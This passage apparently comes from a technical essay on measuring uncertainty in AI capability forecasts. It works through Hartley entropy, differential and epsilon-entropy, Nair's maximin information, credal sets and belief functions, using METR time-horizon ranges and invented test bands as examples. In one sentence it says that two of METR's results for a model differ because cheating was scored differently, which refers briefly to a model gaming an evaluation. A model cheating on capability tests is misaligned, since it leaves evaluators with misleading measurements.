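- Additivity: $f(mn) = f(m) + f(n)$. If one question has m possible answers and an unrelated one has n, the uncertainty about both together is the sum of the two.
- Monotonicity: $f(n) \le f(n+1)$. More possibilities never mean less uncertainty.
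- Normalisation: $f(2) = 1$. Two possibilities make one bit.

The case of three possibilities shows how the proof works. By additivity, $f(3^{10})$ is ten times $f(3)$, while $f(2^{15})$ is 15 and $f(2^{16})$ is 16. Since $3^{10}$ (59,049) lies between $2^{15}$ (32,768) and $2^{16}$ (65,536), monotonicity puts $f(3)$ between 1.5 and 1.6. The hundredth power of 3 narrows this to between 1.58 and 1.59, and higher powers eventually rule out every value except $\log_2 3$. Normalisation only sets the unit. *Information and Complexity Analysis of Spatial Data* (2024) points out that Hartley allowed any base for the logarithm.

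Hartley entropy also belongs to a family of measures that Rényi defined for probability distributions:

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\log_2 \sum_i p_i^{\alpha} .$$

When the order α is 0, every value with a positive probability adds 1 to the sum, so the sum counts these values and ignores how likely each one is. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches Shannon entropy. For the invented forecast at the start, over six doublings, order 0 gives 2.58 bits, order 1 gives 2.30 and order 2 gives 2.12. The figure falls because higher orders give more influence to the likelier values.

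The Shannon entropy of any distribution on a set of n values is at most $\log_2 n$. Shannon entropy is the average of $\log_2(1/p_i)$, weighted by $p_i$, and the average of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average. The average of $1/p_i$, with the same weights, is at most n. A forecaster who knows only the range therefore knows an upper bound on the Shannon entropy of any distribution that someone else might put on it.

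A uniform distribution has the maximum entropy, so it has the same number of bits as the range alone. The systems scientist George Klir (1999), in *Uncertainty and Information Measures for Imprecise Probabilities*, observes that someone with the uniform distribution has enough information to bet rationally, while someone with only the range does not. Klir (2007), in *Uncertainty and Information*, treats the two measures as applying to different types of uncertainty, although both use bits.

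### Measuring length

Sol's horizon could be any number of hours in the interval, so counting its possible values gives infinity. For continuous quantities, Nair uses the differential 0-entropy, which replaces the count with a length, or with an area or volume if there are several unknowns:

$$h_0[X] = \log_2 \mu\big([\![X]\!]\big).$$

The interval from 11.3 to 270 hours is 258.7 hours long, so its entropy is 8.02 bits. In minutes, its length is 15,522 and its entropy is 13.92 bits. The extra 5.91 bits are $\log_2 60$. In working years of 2,000 hours, the length is 0.129 and the entropy is −2.95 bits. A negative value means only that the range is shorter than one unit. A range with a single point has an entropy of minus infinity.

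Without the cap, the range has infinite length and infinite entropy. The finite figure also depends heavily on where the cap is set. Moving it from 270 to 540 hours raises the entropy to 9.05 bits, even though no one's knowledge of Sol has changed.

Like Shannon entropy, its continuous counterpart has a maximum. *Information Measures for Entropy and Symmetry* (2022) shows that only the uniform distribution reaches this maximum, which equals the logarithm of the volume of the space. But a distribution is uniform only with respect to some scale, so the entropy depends on which scale is chosen.

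Forecasters usually plot time horizons on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance. The interval from 11.3 to 270 hours spans 4.58 doublings, which gives an entropy of 2.19 bits. Hours and minutes now give the same answer, because only the ratio between the ends matters. But the entropy still depends on the unit used to measure distance on the scale. Counting tenfold increases instead of doublings gives a length of 1.38 and an entropy of 0.46 bits.

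The scale also affects how much each end of the range matters. The cautious lower end for Sol, which allows for sampling error, was about 5 hours. Using it instead of 11.3 hours raises the entropy from 8.02 to only 8.05 bits when the range is measured in hours, but from 2.19 to 2.52 bits when it is measured in doublings. More than half of the range's length in hours lies between 135 and 270 hours, a single doubling.

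### Counting cells

Another approach is to choose how precisely one wants to know the answer and count how many cells of that size it takes to cover the range. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov called the logarithm of this number the epsilon-entropy, where epsilon (ε) is the size of the cells:

$$H_\varepsilon[X] = \log_2 N_\varepsilon ,$$

with $N_\varepsilon$ the smallest number of cells that will do. With cells of one doubling, Sol's interval needs five, because four would reach only from 11.3 to 180.8 hours. That makes 2.32 bits. Cells of half a doubling bring it to ten cells and 3.32 bits.

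Covering the interval with one-hour cells takes 259 cells, which again gives 8.02 bits. So a differential 0-entropy has an implicit resolution of about one hour when measured in hours, and a minute when measured in minutes. With epsilon-entropy, the forecaster has to state the resolution.

| Measure | Size | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Length in hours | 258.7 | 8.02 |
| Length in minutes | 15,522 | 13.92 |
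| Length in doublings | 4.58 | 2.19 |
| Cells of one doubling | 5 | 2.32 |
| METR's three results as the only possibilities | 3 | 1.58 |

Papers define ε differently, so anyone who takes an epsilon-entropy from the literature needs to check the definition. Nair's cells have a diameter of at most ε. *Non-Stochastic Information Theory* (Rangi and Franceschetti, 2019) describes Kolmogorov's measure with balls of radius ε, which are 2ε long on a line. With ε set to one doubling, it would take three of these balls to cover Sol's interval, giving an entropy of 1.58 bits. A fixed grid can also add a cell. If the cells have to start at powers of two (8 to 16 hours, 16 to 32 and so on), the interval touches six of them.

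### What the bits mean

The number of bits is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the answer, if each question splits the remaining possibilities in half. Eight cells take three questions. Five cells have 2.32 bits, which rounds up to three questions in the worst case. The fraction matters when you combine several unknowns. Three unrelated quantities with five cells each have 125 combinations, or 6.97 bits, so seven questions about the combinations are enough, while asking about each quantity separately could take nine.

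Bits add up in this way only if the quantities are unrelated. Covering METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, would take four cells of one doubling each. If the horizons of Sol and Opus 4.5 could occur in any combination, there would be 20 pairs of cells, or 4.32 bits of uncertainty. But the two horizons are related, so some pairs are impossible. If only 10 of the 20 were possible, 3.32 bits would remain. Klir requires any measure of uncertainty to be subadditive, meaning that the joint uncertainty never exceeds the sum of the separate uncertainties.

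Two sizes can be compared if they refer to the same kind of quantity on the same scale, with the same unit or cell size. A difference of one bit then means one range is twice as large as the other. The interval for Opus 4.5 is 18.6 hours long and has an entropy of 4.22 bits, so Sol's has 3.80 bits more and is about 14 times as long. Measuring in minutes instead adds 5.91 bits to both entropies, so the difference between them stays the same.

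Sol's interval is only 1.3 times as long when measured in doublings. The choice of unit can even change which of two ranges is longer. A range of 100 to 200 hours is nearly seven times as long in hours as a range of 1 to 16 hours, but only a quarter as long in doublings. A claim that uncertainty about AI time horizons has grown can therefore be true in hours but false in doublings.

The 2.32 bits for the five cells should not be compared with the 1.58 bits for METR's three results. The first figure measures uncertainty about where the horizon lies, to the nearest doubling, while the second measures uncertainty about which of the three results is right, assuming no other number is possible.

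### Scores that only rank models

An hour is a fixed length of time, but most AI capability figures are benchmark scores, which may show that one model is better than another without showing by how much. Two ranges of equal width in points may therefore cover different ranges of ability. For example, forecasts of 40% to 50% and 85% to 95% for a future model's score are both ten points wide, but the last few questions on a test may be far harder than the ones in the middle, or a few of them may be faulty and fail to measure ability.

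Test designers often convert scores to a scale of ability with an S-shaped curve, such as the logistic curve METR fits to its tasks. On the logistic scale, the range from 85% to 95% is three times as wide as the range from 40% to 50%. On the scale given by the normal distribution's curve, which looks much the same in the middle, it is 2.4 times as wide. The scores alone do not determine which curve is right. If we trust only the ranking, we can stretch any part of the scale and fit the data equally well, so we can make either range the wider one.

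If one range lies entirely inside another, it is no larger than the other on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. So a forecaster who narrows 40–60% to 45–55% has reduced the uncertainty, but can't say whether they have halved it. Another way to measure a range is to count the existing models that score between its two ends. This doesn't require distances between scores, but the count goes up when companies release more versions, even if nothing else has changed.

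Time horizons do not fully avoid this problem. They are measured in hours of human working time, but ten more hours may not be the same gain in ability at 11 hours as at 260. Many people therefore find it more natural to count doublings, but this assumes a view of what capability is, and data on task lengths cannot show whether that view is right.

### Letting a decision set the cells

The scale matters much less if the forecaster knows what the range is for. Suppose a company applies light controls to AI models with a time horizon below 40 hours, stricter ones from 40 to 160 hours and the strictest above 160 hours. It needs to know only which of these three bands the horizon falls in. Sol's interval overlaps all three, so its size for this purpose is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. A range of 100 to 150 hours would have a size of zero bits, because the company would already know which controls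 to apply.

These sizes are the same in hours, minutes and doublings, because the thresholds convert along with the ends of the range. The cap is also unnecessary, because "11.3 hours or more" covers the same three cells as 11.3 to 270 hours. The method also works for benchmark scores, if somebody can say at which score they would act differently.

This seems to be the best available answer to the scale problem, but the bits measure how much one user still has to find out, not ignorance about AI in general. Ranges of 39 to 41 hours and 20 to 150 hours both count as one bit, because each crosses one threshold. A second company whose only threshold is 8 hours would find no uncertainty in Sol's interval. The bits also count all cells equally, even if a mistake about the top one would do far more harm.

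### Diameter and other measures of size

Not every measure of size uses logarithms or lengths. Rangi and Franceschetti define a general class, which they call uncertainty functions. An uncertainty function m gives each set of possible values a number such that

$$0 < m(S) < \infty \ \text{ for } S \neq \emptyset, \qquad m(\emptyset) = 0, \qquad \max\{m(S_1), m(S_2)\} \le m(S_1 \cup S_2).$$

The measure must give every non-empty set a finite, positive size, and the union of two sets must never be smaller than either set. Counting the elements meets these requirements for finite sets. Length needs an adjustment, because a single point has length zero. In an example about the times at which three people finish a walk, Rangi and Franceschetti add 10 minutes to the length of every non-empty set of times, so that even a single moment has a positive size. If the measure is length, the finite-size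 requirement excludes the range "11.3 hours or more", because its length is infinite.

Their other example is the diameter, the largest distance between two points in the set. An interval's diameter equals its length, but the two differ if the range has a gap. Suppose new runs showed that Sol's horizon was either 11.3 to 15 hours or 250 to 270 hours. The length would fall from 258.7 hours to 23.7, while the diameter would stay at 258.7. The length reflects how much remains possible. The diameter is more useful to someone who has to name one value from the range, since it is the largest error they could make.

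The definition lets the user choose m. It guarantees that a larger set never counts as smaller, but it does not specify how much a given difference matters.

Klir and his co-author Yuan wanted a continuous measure that behaves more like Hartley's, with no negative values and a size of zero for a single point. Their Hartley-like measure applies to convex sets, which have no gaps or dents. For a convex set A in n dimensions it is

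$$HL(A) = \min_{t \in T}\, \log_2\!\left[\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+\mu(A_{i_t})\big) + \mu(A) - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\mu(A_{i_t})\right].$$

$\mu(A)$ is the volume of the set, and $\mu(A_{i_t})$ is the width of its projection onto axis i. T contains all rotations of the perpendicular axes, and the formula uses the rotation that gives the smallest result. Klir's 1999 overview and Harmanec's *Measures of Uncertainty and Information* (1999) both give the formula with a natural logarithm. Using base 2 here only converts the result to bits.

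In one dimension, the volume and the shadow are both the length L, so the formula reduces to $\log_2(1 + L)$. Measured in hours, Sol's interval is still 8.02 bits, because adding 1 to 258.7 barely changes the logarithm. Measured in doublings, it is 2.48 bits instead of 2.19, and in working years it is 0.18 bits instead of −2.95.

In two dimensions, the expression in the brackets is 1 plus the two widths plus the area. Because it includes the widths, the Hartley-like measure can handle quantities that move together. Suppose two models' horizons each span 4.58 doublings. If the horizons are unrelated, the possible pairs fill a square, and the measure is 4.96 bits, twice the 2.48 bits for one model. If they always rise and fall by the same amount, the pairs lie on a diagonal line with no area. The differential 0-entropy is then minus infinity, as if nothing were left to learn, while the Hartley-like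 measure, calculated with one axis along the line, is 2.90 bits.

Klir reports proofs that the measure is monotone, subadditive, additive and continuous, and that it does not change when the axes are rotated. It still depends on the unit, and now the difference between two intervals does too. With the differential 0-entropy, the gap between Sol's interval and that of Opus 4.5 was 3.80 bits in any unit of time. With the Hartley-like measure, it is 3.73 bits in hours but 0.16 bits in working years, because the 1 added to each length is much larger than the lengths themselves when they are measured in years.

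Klir's remedy is to fix a full range for each variable in the application and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. For a single variable, the size then lies between zero and one bit. This works for a test score, which has natural limits, but a time horizon has no maximum. If the full range is 0 to 1,000 hours, the size of Sol's interval is 0.33 bits, and if it is 0 to 10,000 hours, the size is 0.04 bits. The size falls because the forecaster added values to the full range that the evidence already ruled out. This is hard to reconcile with another requirement in Klir's later list, that adding unsupported alternatives should leave the amount of uncertainty unchanged.

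### The spread of expert answers

When a range comes from the highest and lowest answers in a survey of experts, how fast it widens as more of them respond depends on how the answers scatter. If they follow a normal distribution and the experts answer independently, the average distance between the highest and the lowest is:

| Number of experts | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
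| Spread in standard deviations | 1.13 | 2.33 | 3.08 | 3.73 | 5.02 | 6.48 |

Suppose experts are forecasting a time horizon, and their answers have a standard deviation of one doubling. The highest answer will typically be about five times the lowest with five experts, and about 32 times the lowest with 100 experts from the same population. With the range measured in doublings, the differential 0-entropy rises from 1.22 to 2.33 bits, although the larger group knows at least as much as the smaller one.

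The growth levels off if opinions have hard limits. If answers are uniformly distributed between two limits, the spread of n experts' answers covers on average $(n-1)/(n+1)$ of the distance between them, which is 67% for five experts and 98% for 100. But the spread still depends on panel size, especially when the panel is small.

Machine learning has a similar construction. In *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) train ten predictors with different settings and use the lowest and highest probabilities that the predictors give to an event as its lower and upper bounds. An eleventh predictor could widen the interval between these bounds but not narrow it, so the width partly reflects how many predictors the researchers trained.

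A small spread shows only that the experts agree, and they may share the same errors. To compare disagreement in two surveys of different sizes, one can draw many random groups from the larger survey, each the size of the smaller survey, and average their spreads.

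## How evidence narrows a range

Asking another expert can only widen a spread of opinions, whereas an observation can rule values out of a range but cannot add any. It rules out the values that could not have produced the observed result.

In this invented example, a model's time horizon is somewhere between 1 and 256 hours. That range covers eight doublings, which we number as bands, from band 1 (1–2 hours) and band 2 (2–4 hours) up to band 8 (128–256 hours). An evaluator runs a test that returns one of the eight bands but may be off by one band either way. The measures come from papers on control, communication and privacy, which do not apply them to AI capabilities.

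### Conditional ranges

Let X be the model's band and Y the test result. Their joint range is the set of pairs that can occur together, here 22 of the 64 conceivable pairs. The conditional range of X is the set of bands that remain possible after a particular result y:

$$[\![X|y]\!] = \{X(\omega) : Y(\omega) = y\}.$$

A result of 4 leaves bands 3, 4 and 5 possible, while a result of 1 leaves only bands 1 and 2. If X and Y were unrelated, all 64 pairs could occur and every result would leave all eight bands possible.

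Now suppose the evaluator runs a second test with the same margin of error. If the first result is 4 and the second is 6, the first leaves bands 3–5, the second leaves bands 5–7, and only band 5 fits both. Nair proves that this intersection is exactly the right answer if the two tests are unrelated given X. That condition means that, for any particular band, every result the first test could give can occur together with every result the second could give. Then

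$$[\![X|y_1,y_2]\!] = [\![X|y_1]\!] \cap [\![X|y_2]\!].$$

Band 5 can produce a 4 on the first test and a 6 on the second. If every combination is possible, it can also produce both scores together, so this pair of scores doesn't rule out band 5.

If the tests are related given X, the true conditional range may be smaller than the intersection but never larger. Suppose the two errors always cancel, so that one test is a band too high whenever the other is a band too low. If both results are 4, neither test was off, and only band 4 is possible, although the intersection contains bands 3–5. A forecaster who mistakes related tests for unrelated ones may therefore end up with a wider range than necessary, but will not exclude the true band as long as each test's margin is correct.

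Repeating a test may not narrow the range at all. A hundred results of 4 leave bands 3–5, just as one does, because the error could have been the same every time. As Nair points out, the law of large numbers does not average out disturbances that have bounds but no distribution. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be −1, 0 or +1, ten tests of a model in one of the middle bands would have about a 97% chance of including both extreme errors, which would identify the band exactly. Without that assumption, the range narrows only if the results happen to differ. Results of 3 and 5, for example, leave only band 4.

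### When no value fits all the results

If two tests gave results of 2 and 6, they would leave bands 1–3 and 5–7, which do not overlap. The model must be in some band, so at least one assumption is false. One of the tests may have been off by more than a band, the model may have changed between the tests, or the tests may measure different things. Two of METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, 5 to 40 hours and over 270 hours, do not overlap because METR scored cheating differently in each, so they measure different things.

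An empty intersection does not show which assumption failed. If all the ranges are intervals, at least two of them must fail to overlap, so the forecaster can start by finding a conflicting pair. If the forecaster instead widens the margins just until the ranges overlap, the answer looks precise only because of that choice of margin. For example, results of 2 and 6 with a margin of two bands leave only band 4.

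An intersection can also be wrong without being empty. Suppose the model is in band 5. One test gives a 4, so its range of 3–5 is correct, but the other is off by three bands and gives a 2, for a range of 1–3. The two ranges share only band 3, so the forecaster gets an answer that is as narrow as possible but false, and sees no contradiction that would reveal the error.

### How much a test guarantees

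In 1965, Kolmogorov proposed measuring the information gained from a result by comparing the size of the range before and after:

$$\log_2 \frac{\big|[\![X]\!]\big|}{\big|[\![X|y]\!]\big|}.$$

A result of 4 reduces eight bands to three, a gain of $\log_2(8/3)$, or 1.42 bits. A result of 1 reduces them to two, a gain of 2 bits. *Measuring Information Leakage in Non-stochastic Brute-Force Guessing* (Ding and Farokhi, 2021) interprets this gain in terms of guessing. Someone who guesses one band at a time and can check each guess needs up to eight guesses before the test, but at most three after a result of 4.

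Kolmogorov's gain depends on the result, so it cannot rate a test that nobody has run yet. For that purpose, 0-information takes the smallest gain over all possible results:

$$I_0[X;Y] = \min_{y}\, \log_2 \frac{\big|[\![X]\!]\big|}{\big|[\![X|y]\!]\big|}.$$

For a continuous quantity, lengths replace the counts. The test with a margin of one band has 1.42 bits of 0-information, because its least informative result leaves three bands. Privacy researchers care about the most revealing result, because it does the most damage to the person whose data leaked. *Noiseless Privacy* (Farokhi, 2019) therefore also uses the largest gain, which is 2 bits for this test.

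A second test identifies bands 1 to 5 exactly but cannot separate bands 6, 7 and 8, much like a saturated benchmark on which all the strongest models score near the maximum. Its worst result leaves three bands possible, so its 0-information is again 1.42 bits.

Nair's own measure, maximin information, distinguishes the two tests. It is the logarithm of the largest number of classes of values that a test always separates. To find the classes:

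1. List the conditional range for every possible result.
2. Link any two conditional ranges that have a value in common.
3. Follow the links as far as they go, and merge all the ranges in each chain into one class.

Nair calls the resulting set of classes the overlap partition and proves that this partition is always unique. For the noisy test, the conditional ranges are {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and so on up to {7, 8}. Each overlaps the next, so they all merge into one class. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the noisy test has no maximin information. For the saturated test, the conditional ranges are {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5} and {6, 7, 8}. None of them overlap, so there are six classes and the maximin information is $\log_2 6$, or about 2.58 bits.

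| | Noisy test | Saturated test |
|---|---|---|
| Most bands that can remain | 3 | 3 |
| 0-information | 1.42 bits | 1.42 bits |
| Largest gain from one result | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Classes always separated | 1 | 6 |
| Maximin information | 0 bits | 2.58 bits |

Maximin information also measures what two people can always agree on if one knows the model's band and the other sees only the test result. With the saturated test, both can name the class, and each knows the other will name the same one. With the noisy test, someone who knows the model is in band 4 does not know whether the other person saw a 3, a 4 or a 5. Someone who saw a 3 cannot exclude band 2, and the same uncertainty connects each band to the next all the way to both ends of the scale.

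Maximin information is symmetric because this agreement works the same in both directions, but 0-information is asymmetric. The result of the saturated test guarantees 1.42 bits about the band, whereas the band guarantees 2.58 bits about the result because it determines the result completely.

### The link to error-free communication

Nair developed maximin information because he found that earlier measures, including 0-information, had no established meaning for communication over error-prone channels. His main theorem relates maximin information to Shannon's zero-error capacity, the highest rate, in bits per channel use, at which a sender can transmit messages that the receiver always decodes correctly.

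The noisy test can serve as such a channel. Suppose a sender chooses a band and a receiver sees only the test result. If the sender uses only bands 1, 4 and 7, the possible results are 1–2, 3–5 and 6–8, so the receiver can always tell which band the sender chose. The sender can therefore send any one of three messages, or 1.58 bits, per use of the test, although the test's maximin information was 0 when all eight bands were possible. Nair proves that the zero-error capacity equals the highest rate of maximin information a sender can reach by choosing the inputs.

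He then uses the theorem to work out when an observer can track an unstable system over an unreliable link. If the system doubles any error in the observer's estimate at each step, the link needs a zero-error capacity of at least one bit per step for the error to stay within a fixed bound.

A forecaster cannot choose a model's band, so the theorem does not apply directly to capability testing. But earlier evidence can have the same effect as a sender's choice by ruling out the bands between those that remain possible. If only bands 2 and 6 remain, the noisy test always distinguishes them, and its maximin information rises from 0 to 1 bit.

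### Which test is better for a leading model

The figure of 2.58 bits overstates how useful the saturated test is for evaluating leading models, because five of its six classes are single bands at the weaker end of the scale. If the evaluator already knows that the model is in bands 6 to 8, this test will always return the same result and can't narrow the range further. The noisy test might not narrow it either, since a result of 7 would leave all three bands. But a 5 would leave only band 6, and an 8 would leave bands 7 and 8. The noisy test is therefore the better choice for such a model, even though its maximin information is 0.

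A test with a maximin information of 0 can still answer a yes-or-no question for some readings. *Non-Stochastic Hypothesis Testing with Application to Privacy Against Hypothesis-Testing Adversary* (Farokhi, 2019) gives the example of checking whether a person is taller than 150 cm with a measurement that may be off by 10 cm. A reading below 140 cm means no and one above 160 cm means yes, but any reading in between leaves the question open. Doubling the possible error to 20 cm doubles the width of the undecided range, which becomes 130–170 cm.

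The same approach works for a capability threshold. Suppose a company wants to know whether the model's horizon is above 16 hours, the boundary between bands 4 and 5. The noisy test answers this unless its result is 4 or 5, and the saturated test always answers it. If the threshold is 64 hours, the boundary between bands 6 and 7, the saturated test can never confirm that a model is above it, but a result of 8 on the noisy test would.

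### Tolerating small overlaps

Two conditional ranges are linked if they share even one value, which makes maximin information very strict. Suppose a test can return "low" for models in bands 1 to 4 and "high" for models in bands 4 to 8. Only a model in band 4 could get either result, but that overlap puts all eight bands in a single class, so the maximin information is 0.

Rangi and Franceschetti relax this with δ-mutual information, which ignores overlaps up to a share δ of the whole range. Two values are δ-connected if they lie in the same conditional range, or if a chain of conditional ranges leads from one to the other and each overlap along the way is larger than δ. Rangi and Franceschetti then look for the largest family of sets that covers the range and meets these conditions:

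- Each set is δ-connected and contains at least one whole conditional range.
- Any two sets overlap by at most δ.
- Every conditional range fits inside one of the sets.

The δ-mutual information is the logarithm of the number of sets in this family. For the low/high test, the overlap is one band out of eight, or 0.125. When δ is 0.125, "low" and "high" count as two sets, which gives 1 bit. When δ is 0, the measure is the same as Nair's.

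Rangi and Franceschetti call 1 − δ the level of confidence. Here it is 87.5%, which is a share of the range, not a probability. The model may well be in band 4, and if it is, the test cannot separate it from either side. The share also depends on the scale, as in the previous section. If we measure length in hours instead of counting bands, band 4 covers 8 of the 255 hours, or about 3%.

A small change in δ can greatly change the δ-mutual information. In the noisy test, neighbouring conditional ranges share up to two bands, a quarter of the full range. When δ is just below 0.25, the δ-mutual information is 0. At 0.25, all eight conditional ranges count as separate and it jumps to 3 bits, the same as for an exact test, although most results of the noisy test still leave three bands possible. A forecaster who uses this measure should therefore state δ and show the conditional ranges.

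### What a range cannot learn from repeated trials

All these measures depend only on whether a value could have produced a result, not on how easily it could have. This is a serious limitation when the outcome of a test depends on chance. Suppose a model passes 18 of 20 independent attempts at a task, each with the same underlying success rate. The passes rule out a rate of 0 and the failures rule out a rate of 1, but any rate in between could have produced the result, so the conditional range is everything strictly between 0 and 1. The range would be the same after 18,000 passes in 20,000 attempts.

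A likelihood measures how probable the observed result is for each possible success rate. For a rate θ, the probability of exactly 18 passes in 20 is

$$L(\theta) = 190\,\theta^{18}(1-\theta)^2 .$$

The result has a probability of 28.5% if the rate is 0.9 but only 0.018% if the rate is 0.5, so it is nearly 1,600 times as probable with the higher rate. A forecaster who starts with a uniform prior (a distribution chosen before the attempts) can combine it with the likelihood to get a 95% interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.97 for the rate.

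The likelihood makes gradual learning possible, because each further attempt makes some rates fit the record a little better and others a little worse. It is still a probability assumption, but it is easier to defend than a prior because the evaluator can check whether the attempts are independent and the conditions stable. A forecaster who accepts the likelihood but no prior can instead compute a confidence interval, which is about 0.68 to 0.99 by the standard exact method.

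Trials narrow a range when the quantity is a count of fixed outcomes. If a model attempts each of 100 tasks once and passes 18 of the first 20, its total number of passes must be between 18 and 98. Each further attempt shortens this range by one. An underlying rate is harder to narrow down, because no finite number of attempts can exclude rates that make the observed results very unlikely but still possible.

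### Priors that evidence cannot move

Another option is to keep the likelihood but replace the single prior with a set of priors, called a credal set. For someone with no evidence about the success rate, the obvious set contains every possible prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* notes that this set treats a quantity and its reciprocal alike, so it avoids the problem that made the principle of indifference fail. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* describes the more general view that the set should include every assignment of degrees of belief compatible with the evidence.

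A forecaster who admits every prior cannot learn from the trials, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. One of the priors is as firm as if the forecaster had already seen a million attempts with a 10% success rate. After 18 passes in 20 attempts, the chance of passing the next one under this prior rises from 10% to only 10.002%. More trials would raise it further, but the set always contains firmer priors centred on any given rate, so the forecaster's range for the next attempt stays at 0 to 1.

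According to *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, some philosophers adopted credal sets because they think beliefs should reflect only the evidence, and a single prior seemed to go beyond it. Inertia is awkward for them, and removing some priors to escape it apparently creates new conflicts with the same principle. The philosopher Seamus Bradley includes the ability to learn in his norms for rational degrees of belief, and accepts that inertia is a major alleged problem for imprecise probabilities. He still argues that some versions of imprecise probability meet his norms better than ordinary probability theory does.

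The statistician Peter Walley proposed a compromise in 1996, the imprecise Dirichlet model. It allows any prior estimate of the success rate but gives every prior the same firmness, equal to s imagined attempts. After n passes in N attempts, the chance of passing the next one is between

$$\frac{n}{N+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{n+s}{N+s}.$$

With s = 2, the model adds two imagined attempts to the real ones. After 18 passes in 20 attempts, its range runs from 18/22 (0.82), which counts both imagined attempts as failures, to 20/22 (0.91), which counts both as passes. These are the worst-case bounds for 22 attempts with two results missing. The range is 0 to 1 before any attempts and narrows to 0.89 to 0.90 after 180 passes in 200.

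Walley's interval, 0.82 to 0.91, is for the chance of passing the next attempt, while the uniform prior's interval, 0.70 to 0.97, is for the underlying rate. The narrower interval therefore does not show that Walley's model gets more information from the data. For the next attempt, the uniform prior gives a single figure, 19/22 or 0.86, which is in the middle of Walley's interval.

The trials do not determine s, which sets how quickly the range narrows as evidence accumulates. With s = 10, the same record gives a range of 0.60 to 0.93. A forecaster who uses the model has to defend a choice of s, which is a smaller commitment than a full prior.

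### When evidence widens a set of probabilities

A credal set can even become wider after an observation, an effect known as dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with a puzzle by Roger White. In a version about AI, a model has either passed or failed a secret test, and a forecaster with no evidence about the result allows every probability from 0 to 1 that it passed. Someone who knows the result writes the true word, "passed" or "failed", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false word on the tails side. They paint over the coin's own markings and toss it, and it lands with "passed" facing up.

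Before the toss, the probability of heads was one half. Now the coin shows heads if the model passed and tails if it failed, so the probability of heads equals the probability that the model passed, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if "failed" had landed facing up, so the forecaster could have known in advance that looking at the coin would replace a precise probability with the full range from 0 to 1.

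White considers this a problem for imprecise probabilities because the word on the coin seems irrelevant to whether it landed heads, but the word is relevant. A forecaster who was sure that the model passed would learn from the word "passed" that the coin had landed heads, and one who was sure that the model failed would learn that it had landed tails. The forecaster in the puzzle has relevant evidence but does not know whether it favors heads or tails.

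This explains dilation, but dilation is still a problem. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that it conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision. For example, someone about to bet on heads might prefer not to look at the coin. Giving up credal sets would not necessarily solve the problem, because Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that a much broader class of theories also allows rational people to become less opinionated as they gather evidence.

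Dilation, the widening of a forecast after new evidence, cannot happen to a bare range, because every value that is possible given the evidence was already possible before it. Heads and tails were both possible before the toss and are still possible after it. A forecaster with only a range never assigned either one a probability of one half, so the toss cannot take that probability away. If a range forecast widens after new evidence, the forecaster must have dropped or weakened an assumption, such as a test's margin of error.

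## Grading the possibilities: belief functions and generalised entropies

A bare range treats all its values alike, even when most of the evidence supports one part of it. Evidence theory lets a forecaster grade the possibilities without giving each one a probability. Glenn Shafer developed the theory in 1976 from the statistician Arthur Dempster's 1967 work.

In an invented example, a forecaster divides the possible values of a model's time horizon into four bands: 16–32 hours (band 1), 32–64 hours (band 2), 64–128 hours (band 3) and 128–256 hours (band 4). Test results suggest band 1 or band 2 but don't distinguish between them, so the forecaster assigns a weight of 0.5 to the pair. A trend in earlier models suggests band 2 or higher, and the forecaster assigns a weight of 0.3 to those three bands together. The forecaster leaves the remaining 0.2 uncommitted.

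### Mass, belief and plausibility

These weights form a mass function, m:

$$m(\{1,2\}) = 0.5, \qquad m(\{2,3,4\}) = 0.3, \qquad m(\{1,2,3,4\}) = 0.2 .$$

The mass on a set is the support for exactly that set. The 0.5 on bands 1 and 2 does not mean 0.25 for each, because nothing in the test results justifies a split.

For any claim A, such as "64 hours or more", the belief is the total mass that supports it and the plausibility is the total mass that does not contradict it:

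$$Bel(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B), \qquad Pl(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \emptyset} m(B).$$

| Claim about the horizon | Bands | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 64 hours | 1, 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 32 hours or more | 2, 3, 4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 64 hours or more | 3, 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 32 to 64 hours | 2 | 0 | 1 |

No mass lies entirely within bands 3 and 4, so the belief in "64 hours or more" is zero. The masses of 0.3 and 0.2 are both on sets that include those bands, so the plausibility is 0.5. The plausibility of a claim is one minus the belief in its opposite. Unlike probabilities, the beliefs in a claim and its opposite need not add up to one. Here they add up to 0.5, and the remaining 0.5 represents ignorance.

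### Ranges, possibility distributions and credal sets

A bare range is a mass function with all the mass on one set. When $m(\{1,2,3\}) = 1$, a claim has a belief of 1 if it covers all three bands and 0 otherwise. It has a plausibility of 1 if it includes at least one of them and 0 otherwise. If all the mass is on single bands instead, belief and plausibility are equal and the mass function is an ordinary probability distribution.

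Possibility distributions correspond to mass functions whose sets nest inside one another. Suppose the forecaster puts 0.5 on {1,2}, 0.3 on {1,2,3} and 0.2 on all four bands. The plausibility of each band then serves as its grade π: 1 for bands 1 and 2, 0.5 for band 3 and 0.2 for band 4. The possibility of a claim is the highest grade among its members, and its necessity is one minus the possibility of its opposite:

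$$\Pi(A) = \max_{x \in A} \pi(x), \qquad N(A) = 1 - \Pi(\text{not } A).$$

The possibility of "64 hours or more" is therefore 0.5, the grade of band 3, and the necessity of "below 64 hours" is also 0.5. The forecaster's actual evidence is not nested, so the maximum rule fails for it. Band 1 has a plausibility of 0.7 and band 3 has 0.5, but "band 1 or band 3" has a plausibility of 1, because every set with mass contains at least one of them.

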